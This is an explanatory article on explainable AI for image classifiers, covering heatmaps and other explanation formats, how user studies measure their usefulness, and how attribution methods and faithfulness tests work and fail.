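# Explaining image classifiers to different audiences: heatmaps and the alternatives

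## Explanation formats, their readers and how explanations are tested

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, such as species of bird, kinds of skin lesion, or chest X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training sets the millions of internal numbers that determine how a network behaves, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it put a given picture in a given category. The field of explainable AI tries to supply these reasons. For images, it has produced coloured overlays, boxes, matching pictures, lists of attributes, altered photographs and sentences. The readers of these explanations include the engineer who built the classifier, the official who has to approve it, the radiologist, and the person using a phone to check a worrying mole. Experiments are needed to find out whether a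 given format helps a given reader, and the results have often disappointed the people who designed the explanations.

### What a classifier takes in and gives out

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, that makes 150,528 numbers. The classifier outputs class scores, one number per category, usually scaled to add up to 1. The category with the highest score is the prediction.

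Developers train the network on a training set, a large collection of images that already carry the right labels. An algorithm repeatedly runs the network on these images and adjusts its internal numbers to raise the score of the correct label. This procedure doesn't ensure that the network uses the features a birdwatcher would use. If most of the wrens in the training set sit in ivy, ivy leaves predict "wren" fairly well, and the trained classifier may rely on them. Researchers call such a feature, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it, a shortcut or a spurious correlation.

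*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) splits the classifier into two stages. A feature extractor condenses the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, and a classifier head turns that list into class scores. Most explanation research deals with the head and the last layers before it, where the numbers are more likely to correspond to something a person could name.

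### One photograph, seven explanations

Suppose a walker photographs a wren on an ivy-covered wall, and the classifier returns 0.86 for wren, 0.07 for dunnock (another small brown bird) and very little for anything else. An explanation of this correct answer could take any of seven formats.

A heatmap, or saliency map, is an overlay that colours each pixel or region of an image by its estimated importance to the prediction. In a photo of a bird in ivy, for example, the bird's upturned tail and the pale stripe above its eye might be red and the ivy blue. The algorithm that computes the importance scores is called an attribution method. A bounding box is a cruder format that marks the bird or its tail with a rectangle.

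Two formats compare the photograph with training images. A prototype explanation matches parts of the photograph to learned patches from training images, so the walker would see the tail beside a patch showing another wren's tail, with a similarity score. An example-based explanation shows whole training images that the model treats as similar, so the walker might see three other wrens, one of them also on ivy.

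A concept explanation scores named attributes by their contribution to the prediction. For a photograph classified as a wren, the scores might be +2.1 for "upturned tail", +1.3 for "barred wings" and −0.4 for "thick bill". A counterfactual image is the photograph altered to change the classifier's prediction. For example, lowering and lengthening the tail and fading the eye stripe might change the prediction to dunnock. A text explanation is a sentence, such as "This is a wren because of its short upturned tail and the pale stripe over its eye."

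The seven formats differ in what a reader can learn from them. Heatmaps show where the important pixels are but not what the model does with them, a limit that Müller (2024) notes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies. If a heatmap colours a wren's tail red, the classifier could be using the tail's shape, its colour, or the edge it makes against the leaves. Concept scores name the property but don't show where it is in the image. Text is the easiest to read and probably the easiest to get wrong. A sentence about the wren's tail could come from any field guide, and according to *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024), a captioning system can write convincing sentences without any access to the classifier's decision process.

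Two further distinctions apply to every format. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and all seven explanations of the wren are local. A global explanation concerns the model's general behaviour, for instance that "upturned tail" raises the wren score across the collection of photographs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, hypothesised that global explanations matter when the aim is scientific understanding or bias detection, and local ones when somebody needs a specific decision justified.

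Explanations can also be either post hoc or built into the model. A post hoc explanation is computed for a model that was not built to provide one, while an interpretable-by-design model computes its prediction from the same parts that its explanation shows. Heatmaps are typically post hoc, prototypes usually belong to models designed around them, and concept scores come in both kinds. According to Wan and colleagues, post hoc methods work on any trained classifier but may misrepresent it, while built-in explanations track the computation more closely but can reduce accuracy somewhat. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as a post hoc method. Their paper is about language models, but the argument also applies to image classifiers.

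### Four audiences

Developers build and maintain the classifier, and they want to know what is broken. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) gives quality assurance as their main motive, meaning testing, debugging and making the application more robust. In the wren example, a developer would worry that the ivy influenced the classification.

Auditors must decide whether anyone may use the model. In the bird example, the auditor could be a conservation agency deciding whether to include automatic identifications in its official counts. The agency can learn almost nothing from one correctly identified wren. It needs to know how the classifier behaves on many photographs, including kinds the developers never considered.

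The walker is a lay user, someone without special knowledge of birds or machine learning, and only wants to know whether to believe the answer. An ornithologist with the same photograph is a domain expert. She already has an opinion about the bird and wants to know whether the evidence behind the prediction agrees with her own reading.

People move between these groups. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites an interview study of 20 design practitioners at IBM, which found that people took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times. In the interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), domain experts often had to audit models. Local explanations in those interviews went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists checking models before release, and seldom to end users. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) adds people who are affected by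 a decision and may want to contest it. Studies of image classifiers have mostly left this group out.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) matches formats to audiences more or less by common sense, recommending numerical scores for developers and validators, and text for people without technical training. The recommendation is reasonable, but it is a prediction based on a design argument, not an experimental result.

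Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large literature database and found that 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, did so. That figure is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation", and Müller, who read full texts, found that abstracts often omit a paper's user study. Suh and colleagues point out, though, that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

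Existing studies also mostly recruit laypeople. At least 61.8% of those in Müller's review did so, while 8.8% recruited domain experts and 5.9% recruited AI experts.

### What studies measure

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Researchers usually test it without participants, for example by blanking out the pixels that a heatmap marks as important and checking whether the class score falls. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a person expects to see, whether or not it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) mentions that plausibility is commonly measured by the overlap between the parts the explanation highlights and the parts people highlight, or by asking people.

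A plausible heatmap can be unfaithful, and vice versa. If the classifier actually used the ivy, a heatmap that highlights the tail would be plausible enough to satisfy the walker, but unfaithful. A heatmap that highlights the ivy would look like a malfunction, but the developer needs that one because it shows what the classifier used.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether the explanation was accurate would already understand the model. Better user performance with an explanation does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with it because the nicer-looking explanations accompany correct answers, but the highlighting would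 be unrelated to how the model reached those answers.

Forward simulation tests comprehension by asking people to predict a model's output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A participant who predicts "dunnock" for a photograph of a wren scores a point if the classifier outputs "dunnock". Designs vary in when participants can see the explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an experiment with heatmaps over time-series plots, participants learned with the heatmaps and then predicted without them, so they had to rely on what they had understood.

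Error detection can mean noticing that a particular prediction is wrong or that the model has a fault, such as a shortcut. Decision accuracy with the model's help is the share of final answers people get right after seeing the model's output. In forward simulation people answer a question about the model, whereas decision accuracy measures their answers about the image. The difference matters because Müller found benefits from heatmaps more often in tasks that directed people's attention to the AI than in tasks about the image itself.

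Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a model and the model's actual reliability. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) measured this match by asking lay participants to estimate the quality of a skin-lesion classifier's predictions over 15 cases and comparing their estimates with the classifier's objective performance.

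Trust is an attitude, and people's actions can differ from it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore separates trust from reliance, the observable act of taking the model's advice. Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Agreement with the model doesn't always show reliance, because a walker may have already thought a bird was a wren before the classifier returned "wren". For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies in the review asked participants for an answer both before and after they saw the advice.

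The last measure is stated preference, meaning which explanation people say they like, find useful or trust. It is the easiest measure to collect, but relying on it is risky. Müller's review cites cases in which heatmaps raised trust without improving joint performance. Presentation can also interfere with people's judgments. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a survey on animal photographs in which the competing methods' heatmaps differed so much in graphic style that pilot respondents got confused.

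Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and report that the field still has no agreed set of measures. The meaning of a claim that an explanation "works" therefore depends on the measure used.

### How an explanation can help and harm at once

A hypothetical experiment shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. Participants judge whether a classifier has labeled each of 100 bird photographs correctly. The classifier is right on 80 and wrong on 20. One group sees each photograph with its label, and the other also sees a heatmap.

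| | Label only | Label and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Correct labels accepted (of 80) | 64 (80%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 6 (30%) |
| Right decisions in total (of 100) | 74 | 78 |

With the heatmap, people trust the classifier more and their accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, but they catch only 6 of its 20 errors, down from 10. The heatmap made them more willing to accept the classifier's labels, which raised their accuracy because the classifier is usually right. Someone who accepted every label without looking would reach 80% accuracy. A paper could therefore report the heatmap as a success based on trust and accuracy, even though people catch fewer errors with it.

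The benefit also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If *p* is the share of its labels that are correct, the heatmap changes people's accuracy by 0.10*p* − 0.20(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds two thirds. If the classifier were right half the time, the same heatmap would lower the same people's accuracy from 65% to 60%.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that when published studies report better results with explanations, it is often unclear whether people decided better or just followed the AI more blindly. Recent experiments with other kinds of explanation show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate at which they overrode wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within chance. That result doesn't establish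 harm, but nothing suggests that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the extra reliance on the AI came largely from cases where it was wrong, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

This pattern does not always hold. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), explanations made no visible difference to overreliance on easy and medium tasks but reduced it on a hard one, where reading the explanation took much less effort than solving the problem unaided. People may well use an explanation to check the answer when doing so takes little effort.

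### Why a study needs a condition without explanations

Researchers can't detect any of this unless some participants get the model's prediction without an explanation. A comparison with people working alone is also useful, but it tests whether the prediction and explanation together help.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 342 people to each classify ten photographs as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. The model classified eight of the ten correctly. People with no help got 73% right. Those who saw the model's label got 79%, those who also saw which concepts the model had detected ("striped chest", "white throat") got 82%, and those who could correct the concepts and watch the prediction update got 83%.

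Without the label-only group, concepts would seem to raise accuracy by nine percentage points. But the label alone gave six of those points, and the remaining three are too few to distinguish from chance. The interactive version beat the label alone once the researchers excluded the 30 of 86 participants who never interacted with a concept, though people who choose to engage may be more careful. For the two photographs that the model got wrong, a rough calculation from the overall figures gives about 70% correct for people working alone and between 50% and 60% in the three groups with a model. None of those differences reached statistical significance, but they are in the same direction as in the invented example.

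Confidence can mislead in the same way as trust. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose substantially, to 49.8%, when they saw the AI's answer. The explanation that followed made them more confident but no more accurate. If the study had measured accuracy only at the start and the end, the gain from seeing the answer would have looked like an effect of the explanation.

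Of the 68 heatmap studies that Müller reviewed, 47 included a condition without explanations. Of these 47, 55.3% reported benefits, 70.2% reported null effects and 29.8% reported negative effects. The shares exceed 100% because one study can report several outcomes. Müller found only two studies reporting that heatmaps helped people with simple image classification, and both compared performance with heatmaps to chance.

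## Does a heatmap reflect what the classifier computed?

A heatmap can mislead because the reader misunderstands an accurate map, or because the map may not match what the classifier computed. To check for a mismatch, researchers need to know what the colours represent, since attribution methods compute quite different quantities and display them all in the same reds and blues.

### How attribution methods compute importance

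Let *S*(*x*) be the score that a classifier gives to one class, say wren, when the input is the image *x*. The simplest method computes the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, which gives, for each number in the image, the rate at which the wren score would change if that number changed very slightly. Turning these values into a picture takes further decisions. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues discarded the plus and minus signs for photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give opposite signs. They also capped the largest 1% of values, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

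Gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. When Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, the gradient at a single pixel swung widely, although the predicted class stayed the same. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient maps *M* of *n* copies of the image, each with fresh random noise:

SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + noise)

About 50 copies of the image, with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, gave the cleanest maps. The researchers judged this by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledged that the dots might accurately show how the network decides, in which case smoothing would remove part of that information.

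Gradients have another weakness, called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a one-input network, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would mark the only input as irrelevant.

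Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a baseline *x*′ that stands for missing information, usually a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the image and adds up the gradients along the way. For pixel value *i*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

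The choice of baseline affects the result. With a black baseline, every black pixel has *x*ᵢ = *x*′ᵢ and receives zero, however much the classifier depends on it, so a black ball on a white background would never be highlighted. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, Integrated Gradients is the only one that always gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The Shapley value, a rival rule from economics, splits credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either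 answer is "somewhat subjective".

Grad-CAM works inside the network instead of at the pixels. In a convolutional network, the feature extractor produces a stack of small grids, called channels or feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last such layer because its patterns are the most meaningful ones that still have a location. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of channel *A*ₖ and averages these gradients into one weight, αₖ. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

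Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ)

Here is the calculation for an invented layer with two channels, each 2 by 2 cells, and the class "wren". Channel 1 has gradients of 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so its weight is 0.4. Channel 2 has a gradient of −0.2 everywhere, so its weight is −0.2.

| Cell | Channel 1 value | Channel 2 value | 0.4 × channel 1 − 0.2 × channel 2 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
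| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 2 | 0.0 | 0 |

The finished heatmap is red at the top left, fainter at the top right and blank below. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted the map to show only evidence in favour of the class, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes spread to other objects. The bottom left corner is blank because it lowered the wren score, not because it was irrelevant.

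Averaging the gradients can also mislead. In a cell-by-cell calculation, channel 1's value of 4 at the top left contributes only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, because its gradient there is 0.1. The top right contributes twice as much, 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Grad-CAM ranks the top left higher because it applies each channel's averaged weight to every cell. Its maps are also coarse. The last layer of VGG-16, a network common at the time, has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Published heatmaps look smooth because the grid has been enlarged.

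Perturbation methods ignore the network's insides. They alter the image, run the classifier again and record the new score. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random sets of patches, collects the scores, and fits a simple formula *g* that gives each patch one weight. The fit minimises

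Σ π(*z*) × (*S*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

where *z* is an altered image, *z*′ is the list of patches still visible in it, and π(*z*) shrinks as *z* becomes less like the original. LIME then displays the patches with the largest weights, ten in the paper's examples. Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits. A classifier may behave too irregularly near the image for one weight per patch to describe it, and some reasons have no location. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why.

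RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers the image with many random masks instead of patches. It gives each pixel the average score of the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. SHAP, another widely used method, estimates Shapley values. It credits each part of the image with the average change in score when that part is added to a random selection of the others. Its values are complete in the same sense as those of Integrated Gradients.

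### Tests of faithfulness and how they mislead

Nobody has a correct heatmap to compare a method's output against. The most common substitute is the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues. It removes pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, starting with the highest, plots the class score against the share removed, and measures the area under the curve. If the heatmap is good, the score should fall sharply early on, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

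Suppose the wren photograph has four equal regions, and the tail contributes 0.5 to the wren score, the eye stripe 0.2, the wing 0.1 and the ivy 0.1. One heatmap ranks the regions in that order, and another ranks them in reverse.

| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail, eye stripe, wing, ivy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
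| Ivy, wing, eye stripe, tail | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

Each area is the sum of four strips. For the accurate map, that is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.29.

A photograph with black holes in it resembles nothing in the training set, so the holes themselves can change the score. Suppose a black rectangle over the wing looks like the entrance of a nest box, and this alone cuts the wren score from 0.90 to 0.10. A heatmap that ranks the wing first could then produce the scores 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.00, with an area of 0.19. It would score better than the accurate map, although the wing had little to do with the original prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the same risk for insertion, where an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas may lead the classifier to predict a balloon. They reduce this risk by starting insertion from a blurred image, but they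 keep constant colours for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion curve favours maps with small, sharp highlights, while the insertion curve favours spread-out ones. This helps to explain why RISE did best on insertion in that paper and the paper's own method did best on deletion. If a paper reports only one curve, its scores may reflect how sharp the maps are as much as how faithful they are.

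Retraining addresses the problem of unfamiliar images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the supposedly important pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy drops. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop should mean that the deletion removed information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an experiment on small images in which Integrated Gradients chose the pixels to delete. Accuracy held steady until 70% of the pixels were gone.

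This result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it looks, because ROAR measures how well a retrained network does without the highlighted pixels, while a heatmap is meant to show what the original network relied on. If the tail and the eye stripe each identify a wren, a retrained network can use whichever is left, even though the original network relied on the tail. The 2018 paper notes that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. ROAR also gives smooth maps an advantage. In the 2021 experiment, blurring one method's maps was enough to raise its score to the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version presented at a 2026 workshop, finds a persistent bias towards smooth maps in ROAR and in a related score called ROAD.

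In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a weaker requirement, that a heatmap which depends on what the network learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised the labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training set and chance accuracy on new images.

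When the network's weights were randomised, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not. Its maps are crisp and attractive, and they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses neither the classifier nor any information about birds. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative values lost their correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of the bird stayed visible because the method multiplies by pixel values, which carries the photograph into the map. Someone looking at that map could easily have mistaken it for a genuine explanation.

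Passing the weight randomisation check shows little, because a map of random specks that changed with every network would also pass. Failing it is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and the images. Guided Backpropagation passed in its experiments on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label.

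Pointing and overlap scores compare the heatmap with a person's annotation. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside a box a person drew around the object. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a related test, turning heatmaps into boxes and counting errors in locating the object. The error rate was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for gradient maps on the same network. These scores measure plausibility, so if a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, an accurate map highlights the road and scores a miss. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a real classifier seemed to use the leaf as well as the insect in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly.

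"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" found no empirical test that could separate three causes of a bad score: a damaged image, an odd classifier and a faulty attribution method. It therefore started from axioms such as completeness. Five years later, a proof challenged the reliance on those axioms.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use a heatmap to predict how the classifier would behave, for example by taking a red pixel to mean that changing that pixel would change the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot guarantee that such predictions are correct.

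Two classifiers, A and B, each score a single pixel with brightness 0.5, and the baseline is black, with brightness 0. A's score is 0.8 times the brightness. B's score rises from 0 to 0.8 at a brightness of 0.25, then falls to 0.4 at 0.5 and 0 at 0.75. Both classifiers score the baseline 0 and the actual pixel 0.4, so completeness requires the attribution to be the difference, 0.4, for both. The attribution therefore can't show whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, as in A, or lower it, as in B.

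The theorem generalises this example. It has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
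- The family of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the image with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

A user then tries to decide between two hypotheses about how the classifier responds near the image, for instance "the score rises" and "the score falls", using only the attribution. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For any decision rule,

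specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The attribution can't guarantee anything better.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all classifiers in the family, and training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and tested whether attributions revealed which way to change a pixel to raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to that pixel at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing. So did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, although these simpler methods sometimes did much better on tables of numbers. The image test was harsh because it examined ten pixels per image, one at a time, whereas people look at regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these image experiments don't measure how badly a reader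 would do with a whole region such as the tail.

Several things remain possible. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and a plain gradient correctly identifies sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the feature and running the classifier again. If *L* limits how steeply the score can change, δ is the range of changes to test and ε is the smallest effect that matters, then *n* random trials on one feature never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability of at least

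1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

When 2ε/(*L*δ) is 0.1, 22 trials detect the effect 90% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. By the paper's calculation, about 20,000 trials give over 90% sensitivity for a watermark of ten pixels. That is a lot for one question, but a computer can run them. Someone with a precise question, such as whether the watermark matters, may not need a heatmap.

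### Why a husky, and why not another dog?

A heatmap also doesn't show which question it answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the pointwise question "Why husky?" from the contrastive question "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Fur, a muzzle and four legs are reasons to call something a husky, but they don't rule out other dogs. The paper also distinguishes questions by level of detail, such as "Why husky?" and "Why dog?" Most attribution methods answer only the pointwise question about a single class, even if the reader has a different question in mind.

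Many methods can answer the contrastive question if they explain the difference between two class scores instead of one score. In the Grad-CAM example above, the weights for "wren" were 0.4 and −0.2. Suppose the weights for "dunnock" are 0.4 and −0.6. The contrastive weights are then 0 and 0.4, and without the ReLU the map becomes 0 at the top left, 0.4 at the top right, 1.2 at the bottom left and 0.8 at the bottom right. The top-left cell, the brightest in the ordinary map, is now 0 because its pattern supports both birds equally. The strongest reason for choosing wren over dunnock is at the bottom left, which was blank in the ordinary map. The pattern there counts against both birds, but three times as heavily against the dunnock.

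Elisha and colleagues propose four metrics for such maps. Each blacks out the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and summarises the resulting curve.

| Metric | Example question | What it measures as the pixels disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why sports car and not convertible? | The lead of the predicted class over its rival, after removing pixels that favour the rival |
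| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why sports car and not other cars? | The fall in the class's probability, averaged with the mean rise across its group |
| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why car? | The mean fall in probability across the group |
| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why car and not truck? | The mean fall across one group, averaged with the mean rise across the other |

They compared ten methods, five on two convolutional networks and five on two transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The images came from ImageNet, COCO and Pascal VOC, three standard collections. These are the scores on Pascal VOC for ResNet-50, one of the convolutional networks, rounded to one decimal place, with higher scores better:

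| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.5 | 5.2 | 46.5 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.8 | 4.7 | 42.1 | 33.0 |
| Score-CAM | 22.2 | 4.4 | 40.1 | 32.0 |
| SHAP | 16.4 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.8 | 2.8 | 27.6 | 23.2 |

Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends Integrated Gradients through several layers of the network, came first on all four metrics for every network and dataset. Grad-CAM was usually second on convolutional networks, but its transformer version came last throughout, so good results on one kind of network don't guarantee good results on another.

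Three of the paper's four authors helped invent the winning method. That wouldn't matter much if an independent standard confirmed the ranking, but the method came only third on CDROP, an older contrastive metric, and it is a bad sign that Elisha and colleagues took this as evidence that CDROP may be flawed. The new metrics also change the ranking less than the argument for them suggests. On the ordinary deletion test, the same five methods finish in the same order as on the new metrics, except that Grad-CAM swaps places with Score-CAM, and SHAP with Integrated Gradients.

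The paper also infers from the higher group scores that a group is easier to explain than a single class, but the group and single-class scores come from different formulas. The published formula for PGS averages probabilities over at least five classes, so it can't exceed 0.2, and the 46.5 in the table must be on some other scale. The four metrics also share the deletion test's problem of leaving black holes in the image, although the paper reports similar trends with blurring and other fillings. The paper describes the framework as aligned with users, but no user judged a map, so the experiment doesn't show whether maps with better scores would help anyone predict the classifier's output.

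### Better heatmaps or another kind of explanation?

Contrastive maps are one attempt to repair heatmaps. Another is to change the unit that receives credit for the prediction, since a pixel means nothing alone and a superpixel may cut a tail in half. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides an image into nested shapes, labels each by size and geometry, and estimates each shape's Shapley value by replacing shapes with grey. The result can be a heatmap or a sentence, for example that a large elongated structure and a small circular one supported the prediction. Because "small circle" means the same thing in every image, the method can also summarise what supports a class across a whole dataset, which ordinary heatmaps can't do.

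Prabhakaran and colleagues report strong insertion and deletion results on five datasets and three architectures, and a user study in which people preferred their explanations to standard ones. This is probably the best evidence that heatmaps can still improve, but it consists of stated preferences and perturbation scores, whose weaknesses are described above. The impossibility theorem doesn't directly apply, because it concerns features that vary continuously, and a shape here is either present or absent. Still, a description like "large elongated structure" is less specific than "upturned tail".

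Other researchers think the heatmap format itself is the obstacle. Two classifiers could use different properties of the same tail and produce identical heatmaps, and faithfulness metrics would not flag either map because both would be accurate. To show which concepts a model uses, *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a network that must pass its information through a layer of learned concepts before it classifies. The class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one example, a "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Each concept also has its own map, whose values add up exactly to the concept's strength. The network's accuracy on ImageNet remained competitive, and participants in a user study found its concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

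This is stronger evidence than a heatmap, because the explanation is part of the computation. It has a limit similar to the one in the theorem, though. The contributions are exact for this prediction, but they don't show how the score would change if the image changed. The network recalculates its weights for every image, so removing the yellow could change what the other concepts contribute, and the score might not fall by 4.3%.

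The two camps overlap. Three of the four people who wrote *Rethinking Saliency Maps* also worked on *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), which likewise calls for explanations that name what the model uses. Its method works on existing classifiers. For each class, it collects a list of likely attributes, such as "blue eyes" for a husky. It then finds a direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to each attribute and draws a separate heatmap for it. To estimate an attribute's influence, it blanks out the attribute's region and measures the drop in the class's probability.

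ConEx names attributes as well as showing where they are in the image, but the names come from outside the classifier. The method keeps an attribute only if it appears often enough in images of the class and if the chosen attributes together cover the object well. This filter is meant to keep incidental background out of the explanations, but it could hide background that a developer needs to know the classifier is using. If the wren classifier relied on ivy, the filter would tend to discard "ivy leaves", and the explanation would list the tail, the eye stripe and the bill.

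## Can people predict a classifier from its explanations?

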